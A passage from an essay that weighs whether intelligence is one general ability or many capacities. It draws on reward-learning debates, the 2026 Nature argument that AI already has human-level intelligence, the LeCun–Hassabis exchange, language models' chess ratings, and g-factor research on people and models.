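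Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, made a more technical objection, which is that a single number can't represent everything an intelligent agent cares about. Suppose an animal can choose between three places to live, with these scores for food and safety:

| Place | Food | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Cave | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
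| Forest | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here w is the weight on food, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the weight on safety. An animal that needs some of both should live in the forest. But whatever w is, either the meadow or the cave scores at least 5, so an agent that maximises the weighted total never chooses the forest.

In this case the designer could avoid the problem by rewarding the smaller of the two scores, but that does not help with every set of preferences. Some agents give one goal absolute priority over another, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number can't always represent such an ordering. A single number also makes it harder to adapt when goals change. If food suddenly matters less, an agent that has seen only the total has little information about how to adjust, whereas one that kept separate records for food and safety could adapt almost at once.

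They also argue that animals do not have a single reward. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and separate biological systems handle them. Even salt involves several signals, from taste receptors to detectors that respond to the concentration of the blood. Animals pursue food, water, company and sex, mostly without representing reproduction as a goal, even though natural selection may favour only reproduction.

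The objection gives the many-capacities view less support than it might appear to. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and the agent they recommend is still a general learner, but one that receives several reward values instead of one. Their biological evidence is more relevant because it suggests that animals evolved several learning systems, though an engineer might manage with fewer.

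### Why language models became broad

If rich environments produce broad abilities, AlphaZero's programs were narrow because each trained on only one game, even though the same learning method worked for chess, Go and shogi. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, also have a single objective, but they train on much more varied material and can develop broader abilities.

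The objective is easy to state. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. A network that gave it 10% incurs a penalty of about 2.3, and one that gave it 90% incurs about 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to physics, other minds or arithmetic, but all of them can reduce the penalty:

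| Text so far | Likely next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| She let go of the glass and it | fell | How objects behave |
| Ann left her key in the drawer. Tom moved it while she was out, so she looked first in the | drawer | What Ann believes |
| Seventeen plus twenty-six is forty- | three | Arithmetic |
| Black is in check and has no legal move, so White has | won | The rules of chess |

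A model could get any of these right by remembering a similar sentence. But there are far too many possible passages to remember, so in the long run it does better by learning what makes one continuation more likely than another. People write about nearly everything they do, so training on text rewards a little of nearly every capacity that people express in words, while a chess program's practice games reward only good chess.

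Silver and colleagues observed that predicting text had brought progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue, which researchers had often tackled separately. But they doubted that prediction would be enough for general intelligence, because a prediction does not determine which action to take, and a system that imitates people may never go beyond what people already do. For example, they thought a vast collection of data about squirrels gathering nuts was unlikely to contain the design of a nut harvester.

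Companies now generally train a model to predict text, then train it further with rewards, which may depend on people's ratings or on whether code passes its tests. The resulting systems are good evidence that broad abilities can come from a few general training methods, but they don't show that reward alone would have been enough.

Language models also fit *The Bitter Lesson* less neatly than they first seem to. As Sutton would expect, they succeeded through general methods and large amounts of computation. But he wanted machines that can discover as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have discovered, and language models learn from human writing, which is largely a record of those discoveries. For example, nobody wrote rules for intuitive psychology into a language model, but the people who wrote its training text already understood one another.

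### Whether language itself makes general reasoning possible

Video also shows much of the everyday world and is plentiful online, but the philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks that language models became broad first because of a special property of language. In *Language and Thought* (2025), he claims that only AI systems with extensive training on language are good at domain-general reasoning, which means drawing sensible conclusions across many subjects, such as objects, numbers and other people's goals, and combining them in a single inference.

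His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million, or some 60,000 times as much. Most of the extra data records details such as the look of the bicycle and the thief's clothes. A system that predicts video has to deal with all this detail before it can work out what follows from the theft, whereas a system that predicts text starts with the relevant fact.

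Language is compact and can describe almost anything, and Rothschild thinks this combination makes general reasoning possible with the computing power we have. Chess notation is also extremely compact, but it can describe only chess, so it can't support general reasoning.

For example, in August 2024 Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that the roll would travel down the slope and might fall off the edge, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. He calls the answer cogent, and it mostly is, though it overlooks the possibility that the roll is standing on its end.

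Rothschild would give up this thesis if a system with no language training could continue videos in ways that showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. He would also give it up if such a system could learn new video and board games about as quickly as people do.

EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours' play on each, comes fairly close to the condition about games. It learned without language, and it makes Rothschild's remark that programs need hundreds of hours of practice on a game look out of date. But it doesn't clearly refute him, because it did worse than people on about half the games and had to learn each one from scratch. Language models improved greatly at unfamiliar games in 2026, but they can't refute him because his test excludes systems that learned from language. A refutation would need an improved successor to EfficientZero or a video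 model trained without text.

Rothschild claims only that language makes some kinds of reasoning much easier, not that all reasoning depends on it, so his view doesn't conflict with the brain studies in which people with severe language problems could still reason. He accepts that animals and infants reason without words, and that people probably learn about objects, agents and causes largely without language. Understanding exact numbers more plausibly depends on language, because people seem to need a system of counting words or symbols to grasp quantities above three.

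If Rothschild is right, language models are weaker evidence for Sutton's view than their breadth suggests. A learning process produced their abilities, but it learned from language, in which generations of speakers had already chosen which features of the world to name. A system that had to work out those categories from raw experience might need much more computation, or some built-in structure, to develop equally broad abilities.

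### The argument that machines already have general intelligence

Some researchers think this breadth already amounts to general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares current models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were faster and more reliable than ENIAC, but they were no more general.

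Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), whose fields are philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, make a fuller version of the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real competence within each.

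No single test settles the matter, in their view, any more than it does for people, so they sort the evidence into three tiers. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes them as follows:

| Tier | Evidence | Do the leading models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
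| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required |

The lowest tier is named after Alan Turing's proposed test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Chen and colleagues do not require the highest tier because very few people would meet it.

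They also argue that a general intelligence needn't be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people. Much of their case is that critics demand things of machines that they would never demand of people. People have false memories, so invented facts don't disqualify a model. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require movement. The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, so intelligence doesn't require independent goals. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year, so slow learning doesn't count against a model.

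Hawking moved normally as a child and a young man, so his case shows that an adult can lose movement and keep intelligence, but not that a mind could develop without a body. The chess comparison works for a skill that someone already has. But general intelligence includes coping with new situations, where a person who needs ten years to learn what others learn in one is at a serious disadvantage.

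Daniel Story raises a good objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics name something humans can do and models can't. They could reply that some of these abilities, such as moving a hand, aren't cognitive. Moravec's paradox weakens that reply, since perception and movement may need more computation than the reasoning we admire. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought Chen and colleagues dismissed independent goals too quickly, because forming new goals when circumstances change may be part of general intelligence.

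### Judging a machine by its behaviour

Chen and colleagues also argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires us to judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that good answers cannot prove intelligence by themselves. A machine that merely looked up its replies in an enormous table, which listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we judge a person, we also know that the answers come from a human brain much like our own, and taking this into account isn't bias.

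The table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table but says this doesn't affect the point of principle. He is right that intelligence isn't the same thing as good behaviour. But the objection has little bearing on real models, which are far too small to store every answer and must compute most of them, so what matters is how they compute them.

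Chen and colleagues treat humans and machines as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature*, calls this symmetry fictitious. We don't fully understand how the brain produces thought, and we have no rival explanation for what people do. We do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens. In his view, that mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to suppose that they understand. Showing that a machine was generally intelligent would therefore require showing that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

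This sets a standard that no machine could meet, and perhaps no brain either, because some mechanism accounts for the behaviour of every physical system. McDermott's argument about Deep Blue applies here, since neurons don't understand anything either. "It predicts tokens" also describes what engineers trained the network to do, not how the network does it. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who made the *Nature* argument, says we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

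A weaker version of the objection is much harder to answer. It holds that how a system learned should affect how much we infer from its results. When a student solves an Olympiad problem, we assume the student could solve many others, because people who can solve one usually can. But a model that solves one may have trained on thousands of similar problems. KataGo's ordinary wins, for instance, did not reveal its trouble with rings. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this kind of objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that claims of general intelligence confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

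### What breadth shows about composition and the gap

The breadth of language models is strong evidence against the version of the many-capacities view that says engineers must design each capacity separately. Nobody wrote one module for arithmetic and another for working out what Ann believes. This breadth is much weaker evidence about the composition claim itself, because a single training process might fill a network with many specialised mechanisms or with a few that it uses for everything, and both networks could give the same answers. Even a complete account of the network would be only indirect evidence about people, because the network learned from far more text than anyone could read.

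The debate over the *Nature* argument supports, in one respect, the view that intelligence is made up of many capacities. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that current models have it in one sense and lack it in another. That conclusion makes sense only if a system can have some of the abilities without the others. A model that writes good proofs but can't form its own goals suggests that this is possible, at least in machines.

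Breadth bears more directly on the gap claim, because each capacity a machine acquires narrows the gap. But Chen and colleagues do not show that the gap has closed. They concede that models don't form independent goals, and they answer the objections about movement and slow learning by arguing that general intelligence requires neither movement nor fast learning. If they are right, a machine can be generally intelligent and still lack capacities that people have.

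High scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that tests measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that the available tests don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so higher scores on them can't show that a machine has all of it. Neither point shows that a machine lacks a particular capacity. Showing that requires testing the capacity directly, on problems the machine could not have practised.

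## The view that human intelligence is itself specialised

Chen and colleagues disagree with most of their critics about whether machines match people, but both sides treat people as the standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* because they think human intelligence isn't general. Their co-author Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of this view.

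Proponents of this view argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Moravec's paradox fits this, since people find walking easier than chess. People are very bad at most other possible tasks, but they seldom notice because they rarely attempt those tasks or even think of them.

Some people call human intelligence general because an ordinary adult can do many different things. Others call it general because people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both arguments are circular, because they measure generality by human activities and then find that humans are general. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are now fairly easy to write play far better than he does.

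This shows that human ability has limits, which few people would deny. It is weaker evidence that human ability is narrow, because losing to a computer at chess shows how well people do one task rather than how many tasks they can do. The best available computer is also an odd objective standard. Carlsen's play would have beaten every computer in 1990, so the same moves would have counted as excellent then and poor now.

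Goldfeder and colleagues agree that human intelligence is made of many capacities, which they describe as specialised. But they see no reason why the most capable machines should have the same ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical part of their case is the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average, and none beats random guessing. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search methods in 1997, after Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples.

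Suppose a forecaster sees whether two days are wet or dry and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as the day before, and another always predicts the opposite. The third day matches the second in four of the sequences and differs in the other four, so each forecaster is right in half of them. No rule can do better, because whatever happened on the first two days, the third is wet in one possible sequence and dry in the other.

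Real forecasters do better because real weather comes in spells. If each day has one of two kinds of weather, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences over 20 days, and the weather changes at most once in only 40 of them. Predicting that the last day will be the same as the day before is correct in exactly half of all the sequences, but in 38 of those 40.

The theorem therefore shows that nothing can learn without making assumptions about the world, and that people can't be good at every possible problem, but not that a broad learner must do badly on realistic problems. Most of the million sequences look like coin tosses, which nobody can predict. The problems people care about come from one world, with the same physics and many of the same objects and people, so a learner whose assumptions suited that world could do well at a great many of them.

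Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist with the same energy will beat it. They present this as another way of stating the theorem, but it is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited. It also assumes that work on one task does little to help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a similar structure, although it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network.

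Their best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded because its design and training were specific to that job. They doubt that a machine that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry could match it, unless the machine developed specialised parts. Some models already send each query to a different subset of their parameters. They concede a lot with this exception, because it allows a single machine to do everything as long as it has specialised parts, which is roughly how Minsky described the human mind.

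### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised, and called our feeling of being general "simply an illusion". He said people play chess badly, for example, because they can't explore the tree of moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory.

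Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. By generality he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's AI models as approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can.)

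Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He granted that Carlsen may not play perfectly, because his time and memory are limited, but found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered in February 2026. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They deny confusing the two, because they think people have neither. Even if the brain were approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its time, memory and attention are finite, so it could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

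This answers the argument about Turing machines well. Anyone with a pencil and enough paper could in principle play exactly like Deep Blue by working through its program, but at one position a minute, they would need about 380 years to do what the machine did in a second. The argument also doesn't distinguish people from chess programs, since the computers that run those programs are approximate Turing machines too. Hassabis did say "learn" and not just "calculate", but being able to follow any program doesn't mean that a brain could learn any task.

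Goldfeder and colleagues have no comparable answer to his point about invention. They say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes designing aircraft, it is so wide that calling people specialised means very little. If it doesn't, people have adapted well outside it. The vast number of problems people can't handle also gives little support to the claim that people are specialised, since most of those problems are as patternless as the weather sequences that look like coin tosses.

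Hassabis therefore has the weaker argument about Turing machines but the stronger one about breadth. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that people have limits and can learn a wide range of things.

The choice of words still affects what engineers aim for. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). This definition makes every human cognitive capability a requirement for AGI, but not necessarily for superintelligence.

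### Speed of learning as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They think a good definition should describe something achievable, be consistent and give researchers something to measure, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these criteria. Hassabis's definition, for example, covers only human cognitive tasks, so they say it isn't really general. OpenAI's definition requires machines to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and checking that would need an ever-growing list of tests. Measuring how fast a program learns avoids that list and exposes a real weakness in some successful programs. DQN, for instance, would have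 scored badly because it learned Frostbite so slowly.

However, the definition of SAI brings back the human standard. An SAI doesn't need to master every human task at once, but it must be able to learn any of them, so a machine that could never learn to comfort a frightened child would not qualify. Elsewhere in the paper, the requirement covers only the important things people can do. That version is easier to meet, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how to decide which tasks are important.

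Speed of adaptation is also hard to reduce to one number. Suppose one machine learns chess in an hour and cooking in a year, while another learns each in a month. Which one adapts faster depends on how much weight we give each task.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any weighting of goals and environments is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless kinds of goal and environment, and no uniquely correct way to list or weight them.

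The choice of weights can change which of two minds scores higher. Suppose a language model scores 9 out of 10 for writing and 3 for handling objects, while a person scores 5 and 8. The person has the higher average if the two skills count equally, by 6.5 to 6, but the model does if writing counts double, by 7 to 6.

On this view, humans are a poor standard for general intelligence. They can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea. People also change what they count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines improve. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He says they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

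Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. On this view, one absurd error doesn't refute a claim of general intelligence. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it a ridiculous label. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

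The same reasoning applies to high scores. People who do well on IQ tests may also tend to have other abilities, but nobody can assume the same of a machine. A language model's above-average IQ score is therefore not evidence that it can cope with everyday life.

Both conclusions seem right, but they have limits. A single error is weak evidence of a system's overall ability, but repeated errors of the same kind are good evidence of a particular gap, as with KataGo and rings. And if one system is better at everything, it ranks higher under any weighting, so the problem of weights disappears. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore remains a coherent idea, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are much more likely to surpass people in some areas and fall short in others.

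### How well language models play chess

Unlike Deep Blue, language models can discuss almost anything, but they are much weaker at chess than specialised programs. In December 2025, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) could still rank more than 50 models by their results against an opponent that moved at random. The best models have since become strong players.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent benchmark, estimates their strength on the scale of the chess website Lichess. The models receive the position and earlier moves as text and play without an engine. If a model tries an illegal move, it gets one more attempt, and a second illegal move loses the game. These are some of the ratings from November 2026:

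| Model (thinking setting) | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
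| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The top rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player and well below a grandmaster. The order is uncertain, since some of the intervals are very wide. But chess strength clearly doesn't follow general progress. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct easily outranks GPT-5.5, a far more capable model that came out more than two years later. GPT-5.5 does about as well as a program that picks legal moves at random, which has a rating of 400. (The random program has one advantage, which is that it can never lose by making illegal moves.)

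Even a small error rate adds up over a game. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being legal and the errors are independent, a model has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in 40. A model with GPT-4's error rate is almost certain to attempt one. A person playing from written notation, without a board, would make some of these mistakes too, but a chess engine makes none.

The errors are much more common in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that every GPT model tested, up to GPT-5, chose illegal moves at least 70% of the time in positions very different from those it had probably learned from. This suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar patterns, even when applying the rules. The rate fell with each generation, and the test predates the strongest models in the table.

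Models with similar breadth can also differ enormously at chess, so knowing that a model is broadly capable tells us little about how well it plays. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from early 2026 play 40 games against each other, without tools or a list of legal moves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished 1,089 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.5, which implies it would win more than 99% of the points in a match between them.

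The best evidence here for specialisation comes from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a small language model to Leela, a neural network built for chess, and trained the connection with questions about where the pieces were and what they could do. The combined system, called QUEEN, then analysed the positions that its best candidate moves led to, wrote an explanation of its choice, and trained on the results. After seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, though QUEEN has about a thousandth as many parameters.

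GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is only 1587 on the independent benchmark, so results from different tests should be compared cautiously. QUEEN's lead is still large enough to support the claim that specialists can outperform much bigger general systems. The lead doesn't show that breadth made the bigger models weak at chess, since they might improve a lot with similar training. Unlike Deep Blue, QUEEN can also explain its moves in words, because it combines a chess specialist with a model that had already learned language.

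## One general ability or many: what intelligence testing shows

People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, a pattern psychologists summarise with the factor *g*. This pattern is a problem for the view that human intelligence consists of many separate capacities. If vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation each relied on a separate capacity, a person's score on one might not help predict their scores on the other two. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance on every test.

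To find *g*, researchers give a range of tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations are almost always positive. The researchers then look for the one weighted total that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, which is a measure of how much people's scores differ. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, that total typically accounts for 40% to 60% of it. If every pair of n tests correlates at r, the share is

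(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

so ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 55%.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

A general factor leaves about half of the variance in test scores unexplained, and not all of that is noise. Someone who knows more words than their overall score would suggest probably also knows more facts, but may be no better at puzzles. Raymond Cattell therefore separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they have already learned. His student John Horn added abilities such as visual processing and speed.

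In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as fluid reasoning are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. Psychologists later combined his scheme with Cattell and Horn's as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The combined theory obscures the fact that Horn, unlike Carroll, did not believe in *g*.

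The broad abilities support the composition claim, because people's strengths and weaknesses cluster in similar ways across many studies. Whether *g* counts against the claim depends on what causes *g*.

### Why *g* need not be a single ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even if no general ability exists. Suppose the mind contains 100 elements, and having a good version of one makes a person no more likely to have a good version of another. Each test draws on 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 50.

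If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50. Two tests that share 25 elements have a covariance of 25, because only the shared elements make their scores rise and fall together. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

Two random sets of 50 elements out of 100 share 25 on average, so the overlap of 25 isn't specially chosen. Ten such tests would produce a first factor that accounts for about 55% of the variance, within the range psychologists find in people.

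Spearman's theory can give the same result. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill that matters only for that test, with equal variance. Half of each test's variance then comes from the general ability, so any two tests again correlate at 0.5. Nobody could tell from the correlations alone which kind of mind produced them.

Later theories explain the overlap more realistically. In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which holds that most tests rely on a limited set of processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. Weak attention can therefore lower someone's scores on many tests, even if their specific skills are good. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads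 well learns more facts, which make the next book easier to read.

### The case that *g* is more than a by-product

Defenders of *g* point out that it hardly depends on which tests researchers choose. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues found that the *g* factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts how well people do at school and at work, and researchers have found a similar factor in mice.

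These findings make it hard to dismiss *g* as an accident of one set of tests, but they don't show that it has a single cause. In Thomson's model, the totals from two sets of 20 tests would also correlate at about 0.95. (The covariance of the totals is 20 × 20 × 25 = 10,000, and each total has a variance of 20 × 50 + 20 × 19 × 25 = 10,500.) The fact that *g* predicts success at work doesn't show a single cause either, since most jobs use many skills and an average of many skills would also predict success.

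The argument for a single cause would be stronger if it identified that cause. Arthur Jensen suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and other researchers have suggested a network of frontal and parietal brain regions. The brain-injury study by Woolgar and colleagues supports the network explanation, because damage to such regions predicted worse performance on new problems. But we would also expect this result under process overlap theory if those regions control attention.

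Both sides can accept that some shared machinery contributes to nearly everything people do on mental tests, but they disagree about whether it is one thing or several. Either answer weakens the version of the composition claim in which each capacity rests on its own complex computation. The evidence fits much better with a version in which many capacities share some of their machinery.

Even a perfect theory of *g* would explain only differences between people. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a similar analysis of body measurements would produce a general factor of size, even though arms and legs are different limbs. Intelligence tests also miss anything that nearly everyone can do equally well. Almost every adult knows that a dropped glass will fall, so answers to a question about it would not correlate with anything, however much computation the knowledge requires. Many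 of the everyday capacities that chess programs lack are of this kind.

### One factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test, as a mental test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a similar factor in a different set of results in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one in tests of creative work, and that factor barely changed when the researchers left out storytelling.

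| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative areas | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

All these shares are higher than the usual range for people. There are simpler explanations than models having a stronger general ability than people do. One is that newer models are better at almost everything. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, the scores will correlate at 0.6 even if the skills have nothing else in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed this trend from its data, and the first factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern has some other cause.

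Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the general factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three correlated factors instead of one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. It is also unclear whether size produces general ability or is linked to higher scores in every subject without it. A larger network may learn everything better, which would be a kind of general ability. But companies that can afford larger networks can also afford more training data on every subject.

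Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, which may also make the models resemble one another. Developers know which benchmarks people will use to compare models and can work on all of them at once. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores show achievement, much like crystallised knowledge in people, and found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight skills and found that, for all but one, training data suited to the skill helped much more than extra parameters. This is weaker evidence for many abilities than it appears, because the researchers used a technique that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which prevents a general ability from showing up as a correlation between them.

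*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that models have specialised abilities beneath the general factor, partly because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once that factor is removed. This is weak evidence, because when five benchmarks count about equally towards the factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The reported average is −0.24. Two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated, which is more interesting. One pair tests difficult mathematics and science, and the other tests simple arithmetic and writing code. But 19 models are too few to establish such a structure.

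Haznitrama and colleagues got more informative results by giving models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one of them, a player opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not yet held it. The player has to avoid pointless searches. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so they mainly had trouble remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

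For the ten models tested, the combined score on the three tests correlated strongly with their average on ordinary benchmarks (0.86). The picture version of one test, a set of visual puzzles, barely correlated with that average (0.09). The samples are small, but a general factor drawn from ordinary benchmarks can miss weaknesses that those benchmarks don't test.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

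Some researchers have used the CHC abilities as a checklist for machines. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities, largely from the CHC theory, and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
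|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts, culture and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, plans, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience taught | 0 | 0 |
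| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
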